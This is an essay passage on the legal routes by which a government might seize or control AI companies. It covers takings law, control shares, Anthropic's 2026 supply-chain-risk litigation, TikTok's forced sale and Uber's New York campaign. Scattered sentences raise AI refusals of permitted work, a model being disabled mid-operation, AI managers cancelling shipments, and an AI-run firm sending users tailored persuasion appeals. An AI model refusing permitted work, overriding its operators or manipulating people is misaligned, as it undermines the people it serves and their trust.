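Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, replied a few days later in the Reason article *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*. He argues that the plan is plain confiscation of private property. Taking half of something is still a taking, and the Supreme Court has required payment for as little as the space a cable box occupies on a roof. He thinks calling it a tax changes nothing, because a government could then take over a house and call the loss a tax payable in land-use rights. The people who made the stolen work can sue for damages, and giving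 half of the company to the government would not compensate any of them.

Somin has the stronger argument, but the tax label is harder to dismiss than he suggests. Merrill points out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that taxes are not takings but has never really explained why, beyond warning people not to confuse the power to tax with eminent domain. If Congress demanded cash equal to half of a company's value, judges might well treat the demand as a tax, however ruinous. The Sanders plan looks different because it demands voting shares, and the government doesn't need to sit on the board to raise revenue. The plan could also face another constitutional problem, because Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population, and a tax on a company's value might count as one.

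A court might even use the Takings Clause to block the seizure, which would be rare. Judges ordinarily leave the law in force and let the owners claim compensation. But if the government took $5 billion of stock as a tax and then had to pay $5 billion for it, the tax would raise nothing, and Congress can't have intended that. Four justices reasoned similarly in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), when a coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. They were willing to stop the law from applying to the company instead of sending the company to the Court of Federal Claims to seek compensation.

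A company that pays a tax in its own stock would probably issue new shares, as AIG did, so *Starr* suggests that the right to sue over the tax would belong to the company and not to its shareholders. AIG's board had accepted the government's terms and later refused to sue. An AI company's board would probably want to sue, but it would need to file before the government's new directors joined.

The bill is aimed at companies that make AI systems, so it would not cover the freight firm, which only uses them. But Sanders's reasoning could extend further because, as Somin objects, nearly every business relies on knowledge that earlier generations produced. A firm whose AI systems do all its work would be an obvious next target.

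### Stakes by agreement: Intel and OpenAI

The Trump administration has mostly avoided these problems by getting companies to agree. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel gave the government about a tenth of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion, nearly all of it from grants the Biden administration had already awarded. Some Intel shareholders have since sued the board and the government. They claim that officials had no right to demand equity in return for grants Congress had created to support chip manufacturing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*.

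The former Pentagon official who wrote the article welcomes the lawsuit. She thinks that the laws the administration cites were meant to provide incentives such as grants and loans, and that only a few agencies have clear authority to buy equity.

Intel issued new shares, so *Starr* is an obstacle for any shareholder who wants money directly from the government. Suing the directors as well makes sense, because shareholders can argue that the board should never have signed the deal. Their argument about the government's authority may also become weaker for later deals. In 2026 Congress was considering amending the Defense Production Act to expressly allow equity stakes, which would make those deals much harder to attack.

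The government may take stock in AI companies next. In June 2026 Trump floated a "partnership" in which the public would receive "pieces" of the major ones. Huddleston and DeHaven linked the idea to press reports about a federal stake in OpenAI and concluded that the administration wanted equity, although the details were unclear. In November Porcaro described OpenAI as controlled by a nonprofit that holds 26% of the stock and appoints the whole board. He mentioned no government stake, which is weak evidence that no deal had gone through by then.

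OpenAI's structure would make a deal easier to reach, because the government would have to persuade only the nonprofit's leaders and the directors they appoint. The investors who hold most of the economic interest would have little say. Somin thinks such deals are also legally doubtful, but less obviously unconstitutional than the Sanders plan.

### Two shares that control Anthropic

Porcaro describes a cheaper method that does not need the company's agreement. He imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking them all would cost the government $200 million, but it could take 51% for $102 million and still choose the board, which hires and fires the executives.

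The remaining shareholders would then own 49% of a company run by the government. In an ordinary company, a controlling shareholder must treat the others fairly. Morris argues that this duty probably doesn't bind the federal government, which no one can sue without its consent. He also finds that the Takings Clause protects minority shareholders only in narrow circumstances. Porcaro thinks the remaining shareholders would have a reasonable claim if the government closed the business, but a weaker one if the business carried on much as before.

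Many technology companies separate voting power from ownership, which could make control even cheaper to acquire. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and has 61% of the votes. According to the documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, a trust holds a single "Class T" share that appoints a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders will hold a "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the value of the company, which was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Porcaro suggests that a government could take only these two shares.

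He accepts that the price would not be zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but it is very hard to say how much. No one has ever traded the two shares, so they have no market price. The nearest evidence he gives is Alphabet, whose non-voting stock trades at a slight discount to its voting stock. If votes were worth 1% of Anthropic's value, the two shares would cost $14 billion, compared with $714 billion for 51% of the company. But Alphabet's discount almost certainly understates what control is worth, because its founders already control the company, so an outsider's vote can't change anything. A buyer who could run Anthropic might pay 10% of its value, or $140 billion, and a judge looking for the market price would have to take such buyers into account.

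The founders and the trust would receive this money. Ordinary investors would get nothing, even if the takeover halved the price of their shares. Porcaro thinks these investors might have a surprisingly weak case. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated mission ahead of profit, and the company has warned investors that the trust could act against their financial interests.

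That argument proves less than it seems to. Investors agreed to let a trust with a published purpose override them, not a government with its own aims. When a court decides whether a government action short of seizure is a taking, it considers the economic impact, what investors could reasonably expect, and the character of the action. Porcaro's point bears on expectations. Investors could have a fairly strong case on the other factors, particularly if the government had chosen the two shares to avoid paying for the rest.

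They would also have to overcome *Starr*, because a fall in the value of the whole company is normally the company's loss, and the government would now control the company. But the Federal Circuit noted that when directors can't judge a matter impartially, Delaware lets shareholders sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board. Directors the government had just appointed would be a good example. Any damages would go to the company, however, so the government would be paying a business it controlled.

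The company could make seizing its control share less attractive with a charter provision that strips the share of its votes if anyone takes it by force. Special voting shares often already turn into ordinary ones when their owner gives them up. After a seizure, the government would hold a share with no power and no economic value. Congress could override the charter, but it would have to do so openly.

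### The price of the freight firm

The table applies these methods to the freight firm. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which its founders kept a control share like Anthropic's. All figures are based on the company's total value staying at $10 billion.

| Method | Cost to the government | What the average shareholder ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Take every share at the market price | $10 billion | $250,000 in cash |
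| Take every share and pay a 30% premium | $13 billion | $325,000 in cash |
| Take 51% of the shares | $5.1 billion | $127,500 in cash and $122,500 in stock |
| Collect 50% of the stock as a "tax" | Nothing | $125,000 in stock |
| Have the firm issue new shares amounting to 79.9% | A token sum | About $50,000 in stock |
| Take the founders' control share | Perhaps $100 million to $1 billion | $250,000 in stock |

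The last method looks harmless to ordinary shareholders only because of the assumption. If investors expected the government to run the firm for its own purposes, and the stock fell by 40%, shareholders would lose $4 billion, or $100,000 each on average, and the government would not have compensated them. Even if it later lost a lawsuit over the whole fall in value, the government might still save money, since its total cost of $5 billion would be half the price of buying the company outright.

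A government that only wanted the profits could copy the net worth sweep. It would collect $400 million a year, or $4 billion over ten years. If the shareholders recovered the same fraction as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's did, they would get about $21 million, or roughly $540 each. But the sweep depended on a conservatorship law and a rescue, and the freight firm has had neither.

Officials who mainly want the AI systems might not need any shares, because they could take a copy of the software and leave the company running. Musser notes that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for an AI system's trained model, and that a trade secret stops being property once the public knows it. If the government published the software, the owners could claim that it had destroyed an asset worth billions. But if it kept the copy to itself and used it to schedule army convoys, the firm would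 still have its customers and its $400 million in profit, and the owners would have trouble proving that they had lost much.

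## Anthropic against the Department of War, 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of defense procurement and tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with it. The government did not seize the company, and the owners kept their shares and AI models. The dispute matters here because it recently tested in court how far a government can go in coercing a large, commercially successful AI company. Anthropic sued in two courts over nearly the same decision. It won in California and lost in Washington, and the judges disagreed about whether the government should have heard from the company first.

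### From a contract to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited two military uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

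In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to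 it, and the judge in California later counted this inconsistency against the government.

Hegseth never used the Act, and the threat to use it failed. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Anthropic's control shares may have made refusing easier, because a trust, rather than ordinary investors, chose most of the board.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that rule, a company that made tank parts would have had to stop using Claude even in its accounts department.

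Officials obeyed these posts quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the General Services Administration told agencies that it was suspending every Anthropic model. The formal justification came later, in a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still discussing and wrote that "we are very close here".

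### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. No American company had publicly received either designation before. In federal court in San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the Pentagon's national security systems. The other designation was under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which gives a company 60 days after notice of an exclusion to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The FASCSA case was potentially the more serious, because an interagency review could extend the ban to civilian agencies, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

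The first rulings came within a month. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation and the orders in both social media posts. On April 8 three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. Truman also had troops in combat when he lost the steel case, but he had no statute to rely on.

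Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one.

The courts were interpreting different statutory language. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that it had considered milder measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment, a job the regulations assigned to the under secretary for intelligence.

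FASCSA covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive was irrelevant. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but thought the broader law did not require one. He also let the Pentagon make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each of its uses of Claude.

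Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that disagreed with the defense secretary would have to give in or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical note on the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud provider that cuts off customers who don't pay would now be a supply chain risk. The freight-booking firm could face a similar problem if it sold its service to the Pentagon and its AI managers refused loads they thought unsafe.

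Anthropic also made the argument that had succeeded against Truman, that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president the power to issue his order. Lin rejected it because the company had mentioned some procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority. A president has a stronger claim to authority when telling agencies what not to buy than when seizing a steel mill.

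### The government's case

The government said it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. After the April ruling, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the president and the Pentagon, not "a tech company", should control military operations, Newsmax reported.

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic's executives explained that the company can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government had no evidence to the contrary and dropped that argument. It argued instead that Anthropic might someday deliver an updated model with flaws that tests would miss.

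That risk is real, but Lin noted it applies to many software suppliers. The government needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular, and it offered several. Claude had refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one military operation. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to the limits.

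The phone call is the government's best point, because no commander would want to depend on a supplier's answer during an attack. Katsas thought it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But the disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Lin's simplest answer was that the Pentagon could have used normal procurement to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's help. The worry about Claude in weapons systems also can't explain why the order covered a tank maker's accounts.

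### Free speech

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Officials were close to a new deal the day after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

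Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same negotiations. The Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety and had kept trying to do business with the company. In his view, it acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential, so there was "no causal connection" between the speech and the ban. Katsas has a point about the years before 2026, but that history doesn't explain why the memo itself included complaints about press statements.

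This argument would do little to help a firm that had never criticized the government. The freight firm's AI managers quote prices and book trucks, so unless its owners or directors had criticized the government, the firm would have to rely on the statutes and due process.

### Whether the hearing could wait

Lin applied the *Mathews* test to the due process claim. The government first argued that it had taken nothing the Constitution protects, since no company has a right to the Pentagon's business. Lin relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which a company must show that officials damaged its reputation and also took away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to be considered for federal contracts like any other company. The owners of a seized firm would not need this doctrine, because bank accounts and shares are plainly property.

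She then considered the risk of a mistake. The main concern in the memo came from a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. But Anthropic did not learn the factual basis for the designation until after it had sued. The freight firm might not be able to reassure officials in the same way, because its AI systems run the booking service from day to day and could in fact cancel a military shipment halfway through.

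Lin accepted that officials may act before giving notice in a genuine emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money. She found no such emergency here, because the Pentagon decides when to install any new model and Hegseth's own order let it keep using the existing ones for up to six months. She found no need for secrecy either, because the government had filed its whole record on the court's public docket. She concluded that a general appeal to "national security" could not justify skipping notice and a chance to reply.

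The D.C. Circuit majority thought a hearing after the exclusion was enough. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given the company a chance to contest them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court justified the hurry partly on the ground that the Iran War had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Pentagon had refused by June 4, three months after the designation, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

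The majority also treated any procedural shortcomings as harmless, because an earlier hearing "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". The quotation comes from Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This is the most worrying part of the ruling for any company the government wants to act against, because an official who has already made up his mind would owe less of a hearing than one who is undecided. Lin had rejected the same argument, because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known how Claude worked.

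### The wind farms in Oregon

The D.C. Circuit had been stricter in national security cases before. In 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell.

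In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the court held that Ralls should have been able to see and respond to the unclassified evidence against it. Henderson, the dissenter in Anthropic's case, wrote the opinion. The government had argued that Ralls gambled by completing the purchase without first asking for clearance. The court rejected that argument because Ralls had owned the projects under state law from the day it bought them. Saratoga Savings and Loan lost on similar reasoning to the government's, because its owner had entered a business in which regulators could take over.

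*Ralls* is closer to a seizure than Anthropic's case is, since an order to sell takes a business away from its owner. The freight firm's shareholders could cite *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence, even if a president said the seizure was for national security. But they could still lose the firm. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could have the procedure it had missed, and did not let the company keep the wind farms.

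The same court took a similar approach on August 18, 2026, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. In a ruling that Lin's judgment quotes at length, the court said that unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify a company before giving it such a label, disclose the unclassified material and let the company answer in writing. But the judges left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered its decision.

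Five weeks later Anthropic, an American company, got less protection from the same court. The Pentagon did not stop using Claude when the Iran War began, which weakens the argument that the war made Anthropic's case more urgent than Hesai's. Anthropic says the decision against it conflicts with the court's own precedents, and on October 13 it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Such requests rarely succeed. On November 18 the administration urged the court to deny this one, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

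### Who came to the company's side

Anthropic had many prominent supporters. In its petition, it counted 15 amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders to a court. The Washington docket lists briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities, 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, former national security officials, civil liberties groups, investors and Catholic theologians. Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief. Only one brief on the docket, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government.

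The employees worked for companies that competed with Anthropic for the Pentagon's business. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. The trade associations were more concerned with their members' contracts. They described frozen partnerships and companies that did not know whether they could keep products built with Anthropic's help.

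These briefs helped in San Francisco, where Lin cited both groups as evidence that the government had frightened other people into silence. But the government didn't dispute that part of the claim, so she might well have reached the same result without the briefs. In Washington, the supporters didn't persuade Katsas or Rao.

Customers mostly protected themselves. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several law firms advised defense contractors to reconsider their relationship with the company. None of this shows disloyalty, because a contractor that relies on the Pentagon for most of its income can't risk that income for a software supplier, especially if another AI model will do the job.

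Of all Anthropic's customers, the government itself found the company hardest to give up. In April the company announced a plan to use its new Mythos model for cyber defense, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin treated this as further evidence that nobody really regarded Anthropic as a saboteur, while the D.C. Circuit considered the continuing work too limited to matter.

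Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government pointed out that the company was growing, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures after March. She was right about the ban on contractors, which hardly had time to work. But the FASCSA designation was in force throughout and evidently did not stop Anthropic's growth or deter investors.

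### What stayed in force

The two cases left the measures in very different states.

| Measure | Legal basis | Time in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | None stated in his post | February 27 to March 26 (27 days) | Lin blocked the agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | February 27 to March 26 (27 days) | Lin ruled it unlawful |
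| Pentagon designation | Section 3252 | March 3 to March 26 (23 days) | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Pentagon designation | FASCSA, section 4713 | From March 3, and still in force on November 18 (260 days) | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Anthropic got quick relief from the orders with the weakest legal basis. It won an injunction 17 days after suing, less time than Truman took to return the steel mills. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension, so the injunction stayed in effect. Lin's final order makes one odd exception, for the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency is exempt in that role because the government cited the law that limits courts' power over conservators and Anthropic did not respond.

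The first three measures would probably have done the most damage. Suppose the Pentagon booked $40 million of freight a year through the freight firm, and other military contractors booked $600 million. An exclusion from defense work like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld would put the $40 million at risk, plus whatever freight the contractors moved for the Pentagon. A ban like Hegseth's would threaten all $640 million. If every contractor obeyed, the firm would lose about $44 million of their bookings in 27 days, more than the Pentagon booked in a year.

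The FASCSA designation was enough for the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once", and contractors had to keep checking their defense work for Anthropic's products whatever Lin decided. A government that wanted to seize a firm could do the same by citing several statutes at once, and the owners would have to defeat every statute that was enough on its own to justify the seizure.

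On March 5, the Pentagon's technology chief ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended around September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the designation was lawful. Even if the full court now sides with Anthropic, the company may not get the work back. Lin's injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to move to other suppliers by lawful means.

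## Users as a lobby: TikTok, Uber and GPT-4o

When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, most of the company's business customers put their own interests first. Ordinary users of a popular app might resist more, because there are far more of them and they have no government contracts to lose. TikTok, a short-video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million American users in 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or have it shut down. The sale went through more than a year after the deadline. Users helped cause the delay, though less directly than one might expect from their numbers.

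### The law and the phone calls

Officials worried that China's government could demand TikTok's data on Americans or secretly influence what they watched, so Congress targeted the companies TikTok relied on. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app starting January 19, 2025, 270 days after the law passed, unless ByteDance sold it first. The sale had to end Chinese control, as determined by the president, and leave no "operational relationship" with the old owner, including any cooperation on the algorithm that chooses the videos. A company that broke the ban could owe $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for all 170 million users.

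A forced sale to private buyers takes control from the owners, as a seizure does, but the state never runs the company. A government could use the same method on the freight-booking firm by threatening the banks and computing providers that its AI systems need.

TikTok fought the bill through its own app. In March 2024 it showed users a notice warning of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP codes and told them to call their representatives. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) quotes an aide whose office turned its phones off because so many people were calling. Some offices told Semafor (2024) that they had received up to 50 calls. An average House district has about 390,000 TikTok users, so 50 calls is only one user in 7,800, but a small office can't easily handle that many angry callers in a day.

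The calls also annoyed the people they were meant to persuade. A House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to none that week, and another aide told Axios that the campaign was "backfiring". The bill's sponsors said in the House China Select Committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024) that TikTok could stay if it cut its ties to China. They had warned that a foreign-controlled app might manipulate Americans, and TikTok had just prompted many of its American users to lobby Congress. Six days after the committee vote, the full House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of March 13, 2024* (2024). Fifteen Republicans and 50 Democrats voted against it.

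TikTok may have gained some time. The committee's version gave ByteDance 165 days to sell, according to Axios, and the final law gave 270, but nothing shows that the calls caused the extension.

An AI-run firm would be even more likely to prove its critics right. If the freight firm's AI managers sent 3 million customers appeals tailored to persuade each one, and those customers then wrote to their legislators, the legislators who feared AI manipulation would have an example of it. The human owners would be wiser to make the appeal themselves.

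### The courts let the law stand

Trump had tried to force a sale or a ban without Congress in August 2020. Federal courts blocked his prohibitions before they took effect, because he had exceeded his powers under the emergency sanctions law he was using. He had the same problem as Truman with the steel mills, and the 2024 law fixed it. (ByteDance also challenged a separate order to sell, but the court put that case on hold in 2021 and never decided it.)

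TikTok sued over the new law, and so did groups of its users. The users could sue because they spoke and heard other people on the app, so they had their own free-speech rights to defend. The freight firm's customers would struggle to make the same claim, because they use the firm to book trucks.

The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected all the claims on December 6. TikTok had argued that the law was a taking because it would destroy its American business. The judges replied that a regulation automatically counts as a taking only if it removes all of a property's economic value. ByteDance could sell TikTok worldwide, or just the American part. Even without the recommendation algorithm, it could sell the code, the brand and the user base. TikTok said a sale was impractical, mainly because China restricted the export of the algorithm, but the judges blamed China for that.

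The judges were right that TikTok had something to sell, but a seller with a deadline and no right to stay in business can't expect a full price. The court also didn't consider whether ByteDance could claim compensation for a partial loss under the looser test that applies to other regulations. The freight firm's owners would have a better case for payment if Congress took their company outright, because the court repeatedly relied on the difference between a forced sale and a confiscation.

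Because of this difference, the judges also rejected TikTok's argument that the law was a bill of attainder, which is legislation that punishes someone without a trial. Congress had named TikTok in the law, but the judges saw it as a security measure that TikTok could escape by selling. They noted that the company had already met with officials for years. The owners of an AI-run firm therefore can't count on a rule against singling them out.

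In those meetings TikTok had offered to let the software company Oracle inspect its source code and to let the government suspend the app in certain circumstances. Officials concluded that even if Oracle could check every line, China could still exert influence through the app's commercial features, so they would have to trust ByteDance. The D.C. Circuit deferred to that judgment. If the freight firm offered inspections to avoid a seizure, officials would have a stronger reason to refuse, because an AI system's code reveals even less about what it will do.

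A week later the court refused to pause the law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Panel Denies TikTok's Request for Stay* (2024) records. The Supreme Court then moved unusually quickly, taking the appeal on December 18, hearing arguments on January 10 and ruling on January 17, two days before the deadline. All nine justices voted to uphold the law, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The Court accepted that closing an app with 170 million users would burden their speech, but found that the government's concern about data justified the law. It considered only free speech, so the lower court's ruling on takings stood.

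### A deadline that nobody enforced

TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of Saturday, January 18. President Biden had said he would leave enforcement to Trump, who was taking office on Monday, but that did little to reassure companies facing billions in fines. On Sunday Trump promised to delay the ban and protect TikTok's service providers. The app came back after about half a day, with a message thanking him. Apple and Google waited until February 13 to return it to their stores.

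Trump then postponed enforcement five times. The dates come from the last order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. The right-hand column shows the time elapsed since January 19, 2025.

| Order signed | Enforcement paused until | Days past the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 | 76 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 | 151 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 | 241 |
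| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | 331 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 | 369 |

The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Trump didn't use it and instead told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and to assure TikTok's providers in writing that they had done nothing wrong. The last order also claimed that any attempt by a state or private party to enforce the law would encroach on the president's powers. The postponements stayed in effect because judges rarely make a president prosecute someone.

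The sale closed on January 22, 2026, 368 days after the deadline and 278 days after the latest date a 90-day extension would have allowed. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together took 45% of the new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors got nearly a third, and ByteDance itself kept nearly 20%. The new company licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. That seems hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm, but the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already approved the plan.

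The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year. At the same ratio of price to revenue, the freight firm would be worth $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and the average shareholder's $250,000 of stock would fall to $50,000. The comparison is rough, because the TikTok price did not include ownership of the algorithm. Still, the delay did more to keep the app running than to get its owners a good price.

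### Why Trump waited

The ban had become much less popular by the time it was due. In Pew Research Center surveys, support fell from 50% of adults in March 2023 to 32% in summer 2024, then stood at 34% in early 2025, when 32% opposed a ban and 33% weren't sure (McClain, 2025, *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban*). Only 12% of TikTok users were in favor, compared with 45% of non-users.

But most of the decline came too early for the lobbying campaign or Trump's change of mind to explain it. Support for a ban had already dropped to 38% by the fall of 2023, according to the Press Herald, and the House voted overwhelmingly for the bill the following March. Congress evidently thought it could ignore TikTok's users. Many of the people who told pollsters they disliked a ban probably didn't care enough to base their vote on it.

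Trump had more personal reasons to listen. In a post on March 7, 2024, he complained that a ban would double Facebook's business (Sherman, Asiedu and Putterman, *Tracking Donald Trump's complete position change on banning TikTok in the US*, 2025). He joined TikTok in June and had more than 14 million followers by the end of the year. In September he told people who liked the app to vote for him (Friedman and Maheshwari, *How Donald Trump went from backing a TikTok ban to Backing Off*). He later said he had a "warm spot" for TikTok because, he claimed, he had won young voters by 34 points, but most voters under 30 chose his opponent (Check Your Fact, *Did Trump Win The Youth Vote By 34 Points In 2024?*, 2024). He could still have had an electoral motive, since politicians act on what they believe wins votes.

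Investors may have influenced him too. Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, owned about 7% of ByteDance, worth around $21 billion. Trump met him around the time he changed his position. A lobbying group that Yass supported had hired one of Trump's former advisers, Kellyanne Conway, to argue TikTok's case in Washington. Trump denied discussing TikTok with Yass, and the timing alone doesn't prove that he did. Good Authority doubts that the reversal would win many votes and attributes it to Trump's growing ties with technology billionaires. An executive from Susquehanna, the trading firm Yass helped to found, now sits on the new company's board.

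The trade dispute with China is a better explanation than users or donors for why the delay lasted a year. A sale seemed close in April 2025, but after Trump announced new tariffs, China made clear that it would not approve the deal. The two governments agreed on an outline during trade talks in September, and Semafor's *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* (2026) reports that both had approved the final deal by January.

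Trump could have enforced the law during those talks and let TikTok return once China agreed to a sale. Users probably had their greatest influence on his decision to keep the app open instead, since no president wants to be blamed for closing an app that half the country uses. Biden's reelection campaign had joined TikTok in early 2024 while his officials were helping to write the bill. On his last full day in office, he left the problem to his successor.

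TikTok's users lost in the House by 287 votes in March 2024, when they had no president on their side. In January 2025 Trump supported them, and the app was back within a day of shutting down. Their influence depended heavily on one official who happened to find them useful. The freight firm's owners would need a similar ally, who could abandon them as quickly as Trump had changed his mind about the ban.

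### Uber in New York

Users may be able to sway city officials more easily than Congress. In the summer of 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a bill to limit large ride-hailing companies to 1% growth for about a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders 25-minute waits or no cars, with a button for emailing the mayor and the City Council. It also bought television ads, and the state's governor took its side. Within about a week, the city dropped the cap in return for data from Uber and a short study.

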